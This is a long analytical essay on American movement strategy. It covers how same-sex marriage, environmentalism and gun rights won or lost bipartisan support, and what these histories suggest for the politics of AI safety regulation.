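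The campaign for same-sex marriage relied heavily on insiders. Lawyers brought the cases, a group of foundations and a few very rich donors paid for the campaign, and some of those donors also spent quietly on state elections. But the campaign also spent heavily on persuading ordinary voters, so it is hard to say how much the insider methods achieved alone.

### Lawsuits and a plan

The lawsuits began without the movement's support. In 1991 three couples in Hawaii sued for the right to marry, after the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Lambda Legal, a gay rights law group, had declined to take the case. Two years later the state's supreme court unexpectedly ruled that excluding them from marriage was presumptively unconstitutional. Congress responded in 1996 with the Defense of Marriage Act, which denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages, and in 1998 Hawaii's voters rejected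 same-sex marriage by 69% to 31%. A court ruling in Vermont led the legislature to create civil unions in 2000. In November 2003 the *Goodridge* ruling by Massachusetts's highest court made the state the first to allow same-sex marriage.

Evan Wolfson, a Lambda lawyer who had helped with the Hawaii case, decided that court victories needed more support. Wolfson (2017) describes a plan to build two "critical masses", one of public support and one of states where couples could marry, which would embolden Congress or the Supreme Court to settle the matter nationally. He founded the organisation Freedom to Marry to carry out the plan.

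The historian Benjamin Soskis reviewed the campaign's funding in a 2018 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), *Philanthropy's Role in The Fight for Marriage Equality*. He writes that the Evelyn and Walter Haas, Jr. Fund first offered Wolfson $10 million if other donors would match it. They wouldn't, so Wolfson started with $2.5 million.

In 2004 several foundations, including Haas, Ford and Open Society, set up a pooled fund called the Civil Marriage Collaborative. It spent about $20 million, and its members put $153 million into the cause altogether. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors says the pooled money went to charities that mostly did public education and very little lobbying. Wolfson's estimate of all private giving to the marriage campaign is only $120 million, so people evidently define the campaign differently.

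The funders also helped to settle the strategy. In early 2005, after a run of defeats, they met the leading organisations in Denver, and by June every major group had signed a joint plan. The plan was to win marriage in ten states, civil unions in ten more and weaker legal recognition in another ten, and to shift opinion in the remaining 20, before seeking a national decision. Soskis thinks that without the funders' prodding, the groups would probably have reached a looser agreement later. He finds it unlikely that the campaign would have won so quickly without their money, but leaves open whether it would have won eventually.

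### Tim Gill's election money

Tim Gill, who made his fortune from the publishing software company Quark, thought the movement gave plenty to charities but too little to candidates. His political donations rose from $300,000 in 2000 to $15 million in 2006, according to a magazine profile quoted in *The Antidote to HRC* (Sullivan, 2007). Nearly all of the money went to state and local campaigns.

Reason's *They Can't Get Married, But They Can Kick Your Ass* explains Gill's reasoning. In almost every legislature he and his adviser examined, two or three people introduced the harshest anti-gay bills and forced everyone else to vote on them. Removing those few, or giving control of the chamber to leaders who would block their bills, would have a large effect for little money. Beating such politicians early in their careers was also cheaper. Defeating Senator Rick Santorum of Pennsylvania, who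 had started out working in the state legislature, cost more than $20 million.

Gill Action, the group Tim Gill founded in 2005, chose the races and recommended candidates to a network of several hundred donors, who gave to the candidates directly. The group did not want its targets or the Christian right to know about the donations in advance. In The Advocate's *The Gay* (2008), its leaders refused to name any legislator they had helped or any state they had worked in during 2006. Crosscut's *Outside gay-rights supporters quietly targeted Northwest legislative races in 2006* (2007) reported that the group's spending in Washington and Oregon became public only six months after the election.

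Gill Action said its donors had given $2.8 million to 68 candidates in 2006 and that 56 of them had won. The profile Sullivan quoted reported instead that 50 of the group's 70 targets had lost. Democrats did well across the country that year, so neither figure shows how many seats the money decided. But the money may have mattered in chambers where control was close. Democrats took both chambers in New Hampshire and Iowa and the lower house in Oregon. Within two years, New Hampshire had civil unions, Oregon had domestic partnerships and Iowa had a gay rights law.

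The group also defended its allies, who had reason to worry because at least 17 Vermont legislators had lost their seats after the vote on civil unions. In Massachusetts, opponents of *Goodridge* wanted a referendum to reverse it, which required the support of 50 legislators in each of two votes. They won the first vote in January 2007. Gill Action then gave about $200,000 to MassEquality, the coalition defending the ruling, and pressed it to hire lobbyists from both parties.

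MassEquality sent staff into the districts to find out whom each wavering legislator listened to. One state senator was a keen sailor, so the campaign found members of his yacht club to talk to him. Another loved Broadway musicals and heard from Gregory Maguire, the author of *Wicked*, who had married his male partner in the state. In June, nine legislators who had voted for the referendum changed sides, and the proposal failed. By MassEquality's count, supporters of same-sex marriage in the legislature had by then won all 195 of their re-election races.

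New York is the best evidence that electoral threats worked. Gill spent $1 million helping Democrats win the state senate in 2008, but a marriage bill failed the next year after several of those Democrats voted against it. A campaign called Fight Back New York then spent $790,000 on four senate races and gained three votes, according to The Advocate (2011). It unseated two Democrats and a Republican, so this was pressure politics in the strict sense. A marriage bill passed in June 2011.

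The new governor, Andrew Cuomo, had also made the bill a priority, and the hedge fund billionaire Paul Singer, a Republican with a gay son, had recruited other Wall Street donors. Several senators said they had switched because so many constituents had contacted them. They may also have feared losing an election, which is a less flattering reason to give.

Gill's methods drew criticism after the marriage campaign was over. He told an interviewer in 2017 that "we're going to punish the wicked", and The Washington Times (2017) presented this as a threat to people with traditional views.

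### The backlash after Massachusetts

The reaction to *Goodridge* was fast and well organised. Thirteen states passed constitutional amendments against same-sex marriage in 2004, Mississippi by 86% to 14%, and ten more did so over the next two years. Most of the 2004 amendments also banned civil unions, which ruled out the compromise as well as marriage itself.

President Bush endorsed a federal amendment against same-sex marriage, and Republican strategists used the state ballot measures to bring religious conservatives to the polls. Klarman thinks this may have decided the presidential election. Bush won Ohio by about two points, while the state's ban on same-sex marriage passed by 24. His share of the vote among frequent churchgoers there rose 17 points from 2000, compared with one point nationally.

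Many scholars concluded that the courts had moved too early. Gerald Rosenberg, a political scientist, had long argued that courts can rarely impose unpopular change, and in 2008 he applied this argument to marriage. Michael Klarman, a legal historian, wrote in 2005 that rulings ahead of public opinion "mobilize opponents, undercut moderates, and retard the cause they purport to advance". *Beyond Backlash* (Keck 2009) also quotes the historian John D'Emilio, a supporter of gay rights, who complained that the lawsuits had "created a vast body of new antigay law".

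Keck accepts that the rulings provoked opponents but thinks they did same-sex couples more good than harm. Before the Hawaii decision in 1993, no state legislature had passed even a limited domestic partnership law. Between 1997 and 2008, elected legislators in 12 states extended the rights of same-sex couples. Keck thinks this happened because partnership laws that had looked radical became the moderate option once marriage was a real possibility. Officials also obeyed most of the rulings, and each victory encouraged couples elsewhere to sue.

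Klarman later moved towards this view, and by 2013 he thought litigation had probably helped in the long run, despite the short-term damage. It made people discuss same-sex marriage, and it produced thousands of married couples whose neighbours and colleagues could see that nothing terrible had happened. In one study, opponents of same-sex marriage outnumbered supporters by 29 percentage points in 2004 and by 12 points in 2008, even though 23 states had amended their constitutions to ban it in the meantime.

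A team led by the political scientist Benjamin Bishin tested whether such rulings turn people against gay rights. The team surveyed more than 2,400 people in early June 2013, shortly before two Supreme Court decisions in favour of same-sex couples, so that it could look for a change afterwards (UCI News, *Political science study co-authored by UCI debunks idea of public opinion backlash*). It also ran online experiments. *Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2016) reported no backlash, even among evangelical Christians. Their later book, *Elite-led Mobilization and Gay Rights* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2024), argues that anti-gay leaders organised the opposition from above, including the 2010 campaign in which Iowa voters removed three judges over a marriage ruling.

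Surveys from 2013 can't show how people felt in 2004, when the idea was newer and much less popular. The finding is also compatible with much of what Klarman first described. Americans opposed same-sex marriage by two to one at the time of *Goodridge*. The ruling gave party strategists a reason to put bans to a vote, and they could pass them without changing anyone's mind. The bans harmed couples in those states, in many cases for a decade, but opponents never got the federal amendment, which would have bound the Supreme Court.

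The question of timing came up again in 2009, when a new group with Hollywood money challenged California's ban in federal court, hoping to reach the Supreme Court as soon as possible. Nine gay rights organisations published a letter opposing federal lawsuits, and Gill criticised the plan at a fundraising event. Leading organisations also told Edie Windsor, a widow facing a large estate tax bill, that the time was wrong for her case, and a private lawyer, Roberta Kaplan, later took it.

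Both cases reached the Supreme Court in 2013. The justices avoided a national ruling on the California ban, but their decision let same-sex couples there marry. In Windsor's case, they struck down the federal refusal to recognise same-sex marriages. Only 12 states had legalised such marriages by then. Judges relied on the Windsor decision to strike down one state ban after another, and by April 2015 same-sex couples could marry in 37 states. The careful plan had won the first dozen states, and lawsuits that its backers had thought premature helped win many of the others. Soskis doesn't think anyone can say whether the lawsuits would have succeeded without the earlier state victories, but Justice Anthony Kennedy's 2015 opinion cited the long record of campaigns and court cases as a reason not to wait.

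### A different message

Voters kept rejecting same-sex marriage even as support for it rose in polls. In November 2008, 52% of California voters backed Proposition 8, which took away same-sex couples' right to marry, recognised by the state's supreme court that May. The measure's opponents had raised more than $44 million and its supporters $39 million, so lack of money wasn't the main problem. A year later, Maine's voters overturned a same-sex marriage law by 52.8% to 47.2%.

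The campaigns had mostly talked about rights and legal benefits. Research funded by the Gill Foundation had found that 57% of respondents thought gay Americans didn't share their basic values. Freedom to Marry's staff reviewed more than 85 sets of polling data and concluded that the legal argument was making this worse, or at least not helping. Straight people thought of their own marriages in terms of love and commitment, and a list of benefits didn't sound like a reason to marry. New advertisements showed committed couples, and relatives who explained how they had changed their minds. After 2010, the Civil Marriage Collaborative also halved the number of states it worked in and asked for polling before funding a campaign.

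In November 2012 the movement won all four of the state votes it faced, including one in Maine. How much the new message contributed is uncertain, because the evidence for it is thinner than its reputation:

| Test | Result | Why it is hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| An early California advertisement designed to create empathy | Support rose 11 points in a week and stayed flat in a comparison county | It compared only two counties and measured no lasting effect |
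| Maine's public education campaign | Support rose from 47% in November 2009 to 53% in June 2011 | National support was also rising |
| Washington State's public education campaign | The campaign credited its advertising with one to three points | The final margin was more than seven points |

Klarman put the national increase at two or three points a year around this time. Over 19 months, that would account for three to five of Maine's six points. Supporters in the four states also outspent their opponents by nearly four to one, about $42 million to $11 million.

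The best-known field experiment on changing people's minds about same-sex marriage was fraudulent. The study, published in *Science* in December 2014, claimed that one doorstep conversation with a gay canvasser could change someone's view for months. *Science* retracted it the following May, after David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and a colleague found that the data could not be right. Broockman and Kalla then tested a similar method in Miami on attitudes towards transgender people, and found that a conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice for at least three months. So the technique can work, but nobody has shown how many votes on marriage it changed.

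Informal contact with gay people probably did more to build support than any canvass. The share of Americans who said they knew someone gay rose from 25% in 1985 to 74% in 2000. In a 2004 study, 65% of people who knew someone gay supported same-sex marriage or civil unions, compared with 35% of those who didn't. Part of that gap must exist because people come out more readily to friends they expect to be sympathetic. But polling for the campaigns suggested that at least half the growth in support came from people changing their minds, and the rest from younger voters replacing older ones.

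### Why some reforms last

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik argues that a reform lasts if it rearranges the interests around it. People have to gain something they would notice losing, and they or their employers have to make plans and investments that depend on the new rules. It also helps if the coalition behind the old arrangement breaks up.

His examples come mostly from economic policy. After Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, carriers rebuilt their networks around hub airports, new companies entered the market, and the government closed the agency that had set fares. By the mid-1980s hardly anyone could have brought the old system back. The tax reform of 1986, by contrast, removed many special deductions in return for lower rates. Few people had come to depend on the simpler tax code, and later Congresses filled it with deductions again.

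Visible costs can undo a reform faster. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the health programme for older people, and charged the better-off among them a new tax to pay for it. Many already had similar cover and noticed only the tax, and Congress repealed most of the law the next year. In *Countermobilization* (2023), Patashnik finds that opponents are most likely to organise when a policy takes away something they have or threatens their place in society.

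Same-sex marriage rights have lasted partly because the people who gain from them know exactly what they have gained. The Williams Institute, a research centre at UCLA, estimates that the United States had more than 800,000 married same-sex couples by 2025. They have bought houses, adopted children and arranged pensions on the assumption that their marriages are valid. Repeal would take something from families whom most legislators could name. In Massachusetts, support for reversing *Goodridge* faded once same-sex couples had begun to marry.

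Same-sex marriage burdens other people only slightly, and mostly by conflicting with their beliefs. It adds no new tax and leaves other people's marriages legally unchanged. Prohibition, by comparison, took a familiar pleasure from millions of people. Religious conservatives felt they had lost standing, which fits Patashnik's account of who mobilises, but after 2015 much of their effort went into narrower disputes, such as whether a baker must make a cake for a gay wedding.

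Abortion is a harder test of Patashnik's account, because it is easy to fit a theory to a reform that has already survived. The right to abortion also came from the Supreme Court and benefited millions of people, yet the Court ended it in 2022 after 49 years. One difference is that an abortion is a single event, while a marriage is a legal status that people rely on every day. Another is that opponents of abortion believe it kills someone, so they continued to see the harm as great. Patashnik's account can fit both cases, but no one could have used it in 1975 to predict which right was safer.

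### How secure the right is now

After the abortion decision, whether same-sex marriage rights would last became an urgent question. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the Court should also reconsider its 2015 marriage ruling, which had been decided by only five votes to four. Three of the five justices in that majority had left the Court by the summer of 2022.

Congress responded with the Respect for Marriage Act, which President Biden signed that December. The Senate passed it 61 to 36, with 12 Republicans in favour, and the House passed it 258 to 169, with 39. No Democrat in either chamber voted against it. The act repealed the Defense of Marriage Act and requires the federal government and every state to recognise marriages that were valid where they took place. To win Republican votes in the Senate, its sponsors added protections for religious organisations that don't want to take part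 in weddings.

The act doesn't oblige any state to marry same-sex couples. If the Court overturned its ruling, many of the old state bans would take effect again, and couples there would have to marry elsewhere. The Court looks unlikely to overturn it for now. In November 2025 it declined to hear an appeal from Kim Davis, a former Kentucky county clerk who had refused to issue marriage licences and wanted the ruling overturned. Wolfson told Love Inc. that he doubted five justices would vote to overturn it.

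Public opinion is less settled than the law. Gallup found that Republican support for same-sex marriage reached 55% in 2021 and 2022, then fell to 41% by May 2025. Support at that point was 88% among Democrats and still 68% nationally. The cause of the Republican decline is unclear. The fight over transgender rights may have contributed to it as a side effect, and Bishin and his colleagues' theory is a reason to examine what conservative leaders have been telling their followers. Majorities in both parties supported same-sex marriage only briefly, and the Respect for Marriage Act passed during that period.

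A law requiring AI companies to test their models would lack most of what has protected same-sex marriage. If it worked, it would benefit people who had avoided a disaster, but they would never know it had helped them. No family would lose its legal status when the law was repealed. The costs would fall on a few rich companies that could calculate them and already employ lobbyists.

A marriage licence also needs little from the government once a clerk has issued it, while a testing rule needs expert staff, a budget and frequent revision. A hostile administration can cut the staff and budget and stop the revisions without repealing the rule. Advocates for AI safety have no obvious constitutional right to assert in court, and they cannot count on personal ties that cross party lines, as family ties did for gay people. Five of the 25 people who gave Freedom to Marry more than $100,000 were Republicans,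 and together those five gave nearly $5 million.

The nearest equivalent to the married couples might be businesses that depend on the rules. For example, if auditing firms hire staff and sign contracts because of the Illinois audit law, they will have a reason to defend it. Developers that have paid to comply may also want the rules to apply to cheaper competitors. Similar investments kept airline deregulation in place, but the public is unlikely to feel much affection for auditors and compliance departments.

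## How environmentalism and gun rights became tied to one party

In the early 1970s, American environmentalism and gun rights had supporters in both parties. Environmentalists can now rarely win the votes of 12 Republican senators, the number who voted for the Respect for Marriage Act, and gun rights groups have lost nearly all their Democratic supporters. Dependence on one party has hurt environmentalists more. They have struggled to pass and keep national laws, while gun owners have more legal protection than they had fifty years ago.

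### Capture and anchoring

In 1998, the political scientist Paul Frymer and the sociologist John Skrentny defined a group as electorally captured when at least one major party makes "little or no effort to appeal to their interests" because it thinks the group is divisive (quoted in The Bulwark's *Are Black Voters Really Leaving the Democratic Party?*). The group's voters then have no other major party to turn to, so the party they support can neglect them too.

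Their main example was Black Americans. According to Frymer's *Obama and the Representation of Captured Groups* (2010), about 90% of Black voters chose the Democrats in 2000 and 2004. In 2004, fewer than 140,000 votes separated the candidates in Ohio, which had 1.5 million Black citizens, but the Democrats still avoided close links with them. In *Uneasy Alliances* (2010), Frymer attributes this to competition for white swing voters, whom both parties try to attract by keeping their distance from Black voters.

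A party captures a group in this sense only if the group is loyal and the party believes that serving it would lose votes elsewhere. A cause that most voters like could depend on one party and still get results, as long as somebody would punish the party for doing nothing.

Political scientist Daniel Schlozman thinks some movements gain by committing themselves to a party. In an interview with Engler and Engler in *How to Take Over a Political Party*, he contrasted pressure groups with what he calls anchoring groups. A pressure group, such as the pharmaceutical industry, works with whichever politicians can help it. An anchoring group gives one party votes, money and networks for decades, and in return helps decide what the party stands for. Labour unions did this for the Democrats from the 1930s, and the Christian Right did it for the Republicans after the 1970s.

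Both movements made sacrifices for their place in a party. In the late 1940s the labour movement expelled its Communist unions, which contained many of its most dedicated organisers, and it still never won serious reform of labour law. The Christian Right came second to economic conservatives for a long time. Schlozman thinks the sacrifices were worthwhile, because a party doesn't drop an anchoring group as soon as the public loses interest. The social movement theorist Frances Fox Piven disagrees. According to Commons Library's *Should we disrupt the Democratic Party or try to take it over?*, she believes movements win by disrupting institutions from outside and creating crises for politicians, which is hard to do to an ally.

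Schlozman thinks a movement needs a party if it wants to change who holds power in America, but should work with both parties if it wants only "some sliver of policy." Testing rules for a few AI companies are much closer to the second goal. AI safety groups also have few votes to offer, so a party would lose little if they left and has no reason to treat them as an anchor.

### How climate change divided the parties

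Environmentalism began with support from both parties. President Nixon, a Republican, signed the Endangered Species Act and proposed the Environmental Protection Agency. Much of the movement's early work was local, such as campaigns against smog in Los Angeles, dams in the Grand Canyon and a nuclear plant at Bodega Bay, California. It was often unclear which side a national party would take. In 1988 the Senate unanimously ratified the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, and President Reagan called it "a monumental achievement".

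Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, which mainly studies the future of artificial intelligence, collected the opinion polls in *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* (2024). The voting scores in the table come from the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that rates members of Congress, as reported in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Partisan Divide in Congress Wider Than Ever on Environmental Issues*.

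| Measure | Date | Difference between the parties |
|---|---|---|
| Public: the government spends too little on the environment | Mid-to-late 1970s | Democrats about 10 points higher |
| Public: the same question | End of the 1980s | Gap closed |
| Public: global warming will seriously threaten me or my way of life | 1997 | Democrats 15 points higher |
| Public: the same question | 2021 | Democrats more than 50 points higher |
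| House: share of votes that were pro-environment | 2016 | Democrats 94%, Republicans 5% |
| Senate: share of votes that were pro-environment | 2016 | Democrats 96%, Republicans 14% |

Heninger's *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship*, from AI Impacts, begins its account of this period with Al Gore. As a student, Gore had taken classes from one of the first scientists to study global warming, and as a Democratic congressman he led hearings against Reagan's cuts to climate research. After the drought and heat of 1988, environmental groups made climate change a main cause. It united their separate campaigns on forests, energy and air pollution, but because it was a global problem, it produced fewer of the unusual local partnerships that had crossed party lines. Senator Timothy Wirth, a Colorado Democrat, said that supporters of energy conservation should "ride the global warming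 issue" because conservation was right even if the theory was wrong. Remarks like this made it easy for opponents to suspect that climate change was a pretext.

In 1989 fossil fuel and manufacturing companies also organised, founding the Global Climate Coalition, which spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political donations before it disbanded in 2001. Conservative think tanks used fossil fuel money to hire experts who doubted climate science. One of them, the Marshall Institute, began publishing sceptical work in 1991, but most others took no public position until about 1996.

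In 1993 the new president, Bill Clinton, with Gore as his vice-president, proposed a tax on energy measured in British thermal units, or BTUs. It taxed energy rather than carbon dioxide, so it fell on nuclear and hydroelectric power, which emit very little, though it exempted wind and solar. Each exemption encouraged other industries to ask for one, and the administration settled for a much weaker tax on petrol. Backing the BTU tax hurt members of Congress in the 1994 elections, when Republicans won the House for the first time in 40 years. The tax was only one reason for the Republican victory, since the National Rifle Association was also campaigning against Democrats over a ban on assault weapons.

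In 1997 governments met in Kyoto to agree limits on emissions. The Senate had already resolved, unanimously, not to support a treaty that restricted rich countries but not developing ones. Gore flew to Kyoto to save the negotiations, which produced a treaty of this kind. Clinton signed it but never sent it to the Senate. Surveys before and after the administration's publicity campaign found no change in overall support for action, but strong Democrats had moved towards the president's policy and strong Republicans away from it.

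### Whether environmentalists could have prevented it

AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* argues that environmentalists could have kept the issue bipartisan by making different choices. Heninger mainly criticizes them for allying with Gore without also looking for rising Republicans. He also thinks they lost support by fighting for badly designed proposals and by taking liberal positions on unrelated subjects. Part of his evidence is a 2021 survey of 17 rich countries. In seven of them, people on the left and right were about equally willing to change how they lived to limit climate change. The American gap was almost twice as large as any other country's, although France and South Korea had similar levels of political conflict overall.

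The comparison supports Heninger's argument less than it appears to. Six of the seven countries without a significant gap (France, Spain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore) import nearly all their oil and gas, so few of their voters earn a living from producing either. Britain, the seventh, is his best example because it has produced both.

*A Review of Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?*, written in the form of a conference review, favors rejecting the full report. It finds very little evidence that congressional Republicans and conservative think tanks were open to an alliance in the early 1990s, and none that environmentalists had dealt only with Democrats. It also says the report seems to assume that the movement could have "magicked up a Republican Al Gore". The review suggests that a clash was inevitable once climate policies threatened fossil fuel companies' profits,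 because both sides were strong enough to get a major party to represent them.

The political scientist David Karol dates the split earlier than Heninger does. In *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues* (2018), he reports that Democrats in Congress scored higher than Republicans in the League of Conservation Voters' first ratings, for 1969 and 1970, and that the gap then widened gradually. The League endorsed Jimmy Carter against Reagan in 1980 and has endorsed every Democratic presidential nominee since. The Sierra Club, another large environmental group, has done the same since 1984. These endorsements are hard to reconcile with Heninger's description of such groups as mostly above party politics until 1992. In 1990, when Democrats controlled Congress, oil and gas donors were already giving 62% of their money to Republicans, while commercial banks divided their donations almost evenly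 between the parties.

The parties had also come to represent different places. The South and the oil states of Texas, Louisiana and Oklahoma moved towards the Republicans, mostly for reasons unrelated to the environment. Karol tested how much this mattered by looking at states with one senator from each party. Those pairs differed on the environment about as much as Democrats and Republicans did across the whole Senate. Since both senators in a pair had the same constituents, differences between states can't explain the gap. Karol attributes it to the parties' coalitions, because each senator depends on different donors, activists and primary voters.

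Egan and Mullin (2023), in *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change*, put more weight on ideology and general polarisation. Climate policy usually means taxes and regulation, which had long divided Americans, and the fossil fuel industry and the conservative movement used that division. The legal scholar Daniel Farber also thinks conservative environmentalism faded largely because of outside political forces.

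Activists therefore probably couldn't have kept most Republicans on their side once the party's donors and voters had so much to lose. Their choices may still have affected how fast and how far the parties moved apart. The Clinton administration made itself easy to attack by signing a treaty that every senator had rejected in advance. Karol (2019), in *Red, Green, and Blue*, adds that groups that change a party also change themselves. Environmental organisations now take liberal positions on many other subjects, though Heninger is unsure whether they began doing so before or after the parties divided.

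### What Democrats did for the environment

Schlozman's argument for alliance has some support here. After a climate bill failed in the Senate in 2010, advocates stopped trying to win over Republicans and worked on uniting the Democrats. This led to the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the most important American climate law so far, which passed without a single Republican vote. Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator from the coal state of West Virginia, could have blocked it alone, and he won concessions that environmental justice groups opposed.

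The law has not proved durable. In July 2025 Republicans passed a budget bill that cut short its tax credits for wind and solar power and ended those for electric cars. No Democrat voted for the bill, from which the Senate had removed the moratorium on state AI laws. Egan and Mullin had hoped that clean energy businesses would change Republican minds, because Iowa, Kansas, Oklahoma and Texas alone had 38% of the country's clean power capacity. Those businesses, much like the airlines in Patashnik's account of lasting reforms, had reason to defend the rules they had invested under. They may have helped save the credits for nuclear power and batteries, which mostly survived, but they couldn't prevent the other cuts.

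Executive policy has been even less stable. President Obama limited emissions from power plants and cars, Trump overturned many of those rules, and Biden began reversing Trump's changes on his first day in office. Trump then reversed Biden's policies in his second term.

### The National Rifle Association

The National Rifle Association (NRA) also tied itself to one party and did much better. The political scientist Matthew Lacombe attributes its power to how its members saw themselves. For research summarised in *This is how the NRA politically weaponized its membership* (Good Authority, 2017), he read every editorial in the NRA's magazine and every letter about gun control in four newspapers from 1930 to 2008. Nearly three-quarters of the editorials treated gun laws as an attack on gun owners, whom they described as honest, patriotic and self-reliant. The editorials focused less on whether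 gun laws reduce crime.

Nearly two-thirds of the pro-gun letters used similar language about "us gun owners", and the letters took up new themes when the editorials did. Far fewer than half of the letters supporting gun control appealed to any identity, and those that did were usually attacking the NRA.

Editors and letter writers might both have been responding to the same events. The NRA also borrowed many of its themes from rural life and military service, so it didn't invent this identity from nothing. But it had extensive contact with gun owners through shooting programmes that drew more than a million people a year. Its members were also more likely than other gun owners to contact officials, and they were sending Congress large numbers of letters in the 1930s, decades before the NRA aligned itself with a party.

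In the 1970s the NRA's leaders planned to move its headquarters from Washington to Colorado Springs. Hardliners thought the leadership was going soft on gun control and becoming too interested in conservation, according to The Nation's *How the NRA Became an Organization for Aspiring Vigilantes (Part 2)*. In May 1977 a faction led by Harlon Carter took over at the annual meeting, mostly during one all-night session. American Rifleman's *Cincinnati '77* (2019) celebrates that session as the birth of the modern NRA. One of the losers called it a "gentlemanly bloodbath". In 1980 the new leadership endorsed Reagan, the first presidential candidate the NRA had backed.

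According to Lacombe (2021), in *A Culmination and a Crossroads*, the NRA's alliance with the Republican Party made gun control bills easier to block. Before the alliance, the NRA had to rouse its members whenever Congress took up gun control. Afterward, when Republicans controlled any part of the federal government, such bills rarely got far enough to require this. The alliance also helped the NRA loosen existing gun rules.

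The NRA's most valuable statute, though, had support from both parties. In 2005 Congress barred most lawsuits against gun makers and dealers over crimes others commit with their products, and 59 House Democrats voted for the law. The group still endorsed dozens of House Democrats in 2010 but has backed almost none in recent elections.

Most of the other large gains came from the Supreme Court. In 2008 the Court ruled that the Constitution protects an individual's right to keep a handgun at home, and in 2022 it extended the right to carrying one in public. Republican presidents had appointed every justice in both majorities. The NRA can claim some credit for those presidents' elections but little for the 2008 case, which a few libertarian lawyers brought. The NRA at first tried to stop the case because it feared losing, much as the leading gay rights groups opposed early federal lawsuits over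 marriage.

### Why gun rights outlasted the NRA's strength

Lacombe thinks the NRA's success made its message harder to believe, because it had always told members that they were under threat. Its leaders responded by warning of other threats, such as socialism, the media and billionaires who favoured gun control. This suited its Republican allies and kept members active, but it made the NRA less attractive to everyone else. When fear and unrest led many Americans to buy their first gun in 2020, the NRA was badly placed to recruit the women, Democrats and people of colour among them.

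In 2020 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued to dissolve the NRA, alleging that its leaders had spent its money on themselves. The NRA filed for bankruptcy in January 2021, but a judge dismissed the bankruptcy case. Wayne LaPierre, who had led the organisation since 1991, resigned in January 2024, and weeks later a jury found that he had misused its funds. Jonathan Goldstein, who now chairs the finance committee, told Weingarten for *Inside NRA 2.0* (2026) that the NRA had spent tens of millions of dollars on lawyers without oversight. He belongs to the faction trying to reform the organisation, so he has a reason to describe the old leadership harshly.

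The scandal weakened the NRA's hold on Republicans. In June 2022, after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, 15 Republican senators voted over its objections for the first major federal gun control law in almost 30 years, which tightened background checks on buyers under 21. On the day of the Senate vote, the Supreme Court expanded the right to carry guns in public, a far larger change than the one the senators had voted for.

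The NRA's gains survived because few of them depended on the NRA. Court rulings stay in force without its money or members, and federal judges serve for life. Repealing the 2005 law would normally take 60 votes in the Senate. Gun owners still vote, and other gun rights groups bring lawsuits. The NRA also needed only one party for most of its goals, because 41 senators can usually block a gun control bill. Environmentalists needed new laws, which one party can seldom pass alone.

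This security depends on Republicans holding enough seats. *The NRA's Post-Election Warning Raises a Much Bigger Question* (Edwards, 2026), published on a gun rights website the day after the 2026 midterms, covered the NRA's warning of new threats to gun rights alongside a call for pro-gun efforts in both parties. The NRA will need a long time to form such alliances because it has spent decades calling Democrats a danger to its members.

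### Where the parties stand on AI

American voters have not divided over AI as they have over climate change. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* (2025) found that about two in five people thought AI would do more to hurt society than to help it, without a large difference between the parties. Democrats worried more about AI's effect on the environment, but the 13-point gap was the smallest for any industry in the poll. In another survey that November, only 17% of Americans wanted more AI in everyday life (Weigel 2025, *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). By August 2026, local anger at data centres had turned candidates of both parties against AI (Weigel 2026, *The year tech started losing*).

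The Trump administration has mostly sided with the AI industry. After the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws, the president kept pressing for federal preemption, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, warned that turning away from AI investment could cause a recession. Republicans outside the administration were openly split. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, wrote that states "must retain the right to regulate". In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory federal testing of the most advanced AI systems.

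Democrats were more united against the industry. Every Senate Democrat voted against the moratorium, and Weigel reported that attacking AI companies suited a party already campaigning against billionaires and high energy bills. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut said in November 2025 that "the AI industry controls this White House". Advocates who need Republican votes have some reason to worry about Democratic support like this. Many Democrats turned against the stablecoin bill once it became about Trump's family business, and Republicans could turn against AI safety rules if supporting them came to mean opposing the president. The states that have passed laws on severe AI risks, California, New York and Illinois, also all have Democratic governors and legislatures.

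Heninger compared AI safety in 2024 to climate change in the 1980s, when most people had not made up their minds. AI Impacts advises movements to recruit staff members, think tank analysts and politicians from both parties, to stay silent on unrelated issues, and to keep trying after one party has begun to drift away. Some AI safety lobbyists endorse a bill only if it has a sponsor from each party. Biden's executive order on AI could not have met this standard, because executive orders don't need sponsors in Congress.

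Advocates disagree about how much harm Biden's order did. Some believe it turned Republicans against AI safety testing permanently, while others think Republicans were rejecting Biden rather than testing itself and could be won back. Hawley's bill and the survival of the federal testing institute support the second view. Environmentalists following the rule about sponsors would not have backed the Kyoto treaty, but the rule also has drawbacks. It lets either party veto what advocates may support, and one friendly Republican may bring no other votes.

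### How to recognise capture early

Polls may be late to show that an issue is becoming tied to one party. Karol notes that Republican voters were slightly more likely than Democrats to support abortion rights until the mid-1980s, although their party's leaders had already turned against abortion. In the 1980s the parties in Congress also moved apart on environmental votes, while the gap between their voters on environmental spending narrowed. When pollsters ask about AI, they should report strong partisans separately, because the effect of the Kyoto campaign did not show up in the average.

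Roll-call votes are a better early sign, especially when senators of different parties from the same state start to vote differently on AI. A second sign would be groups giving their money and endorsements mostly to one party. By the early 1990s environmental groups were giving overwhelmingly to Democrats, and energy companies' preference for Republicans grew from then on. Both AI super PAC networks still back candidates from both parties, but their donors may lose interest in Republicans after so many Republicans lost close races in 2026.

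Those signs would show that AI had become partisan, but capture also involves neglect by the friendly party. If AI safety groups had only Democratic allies, and Democrats controlled Congress and the White House but let strong AI bills die, the groups would be captured in Frymer's sense. This might not happen, because rules on AI are popular with voters, so a party has less to fear from passing them. Democrats could still fear donors, though, if they expected the industry to spend heavily against them.

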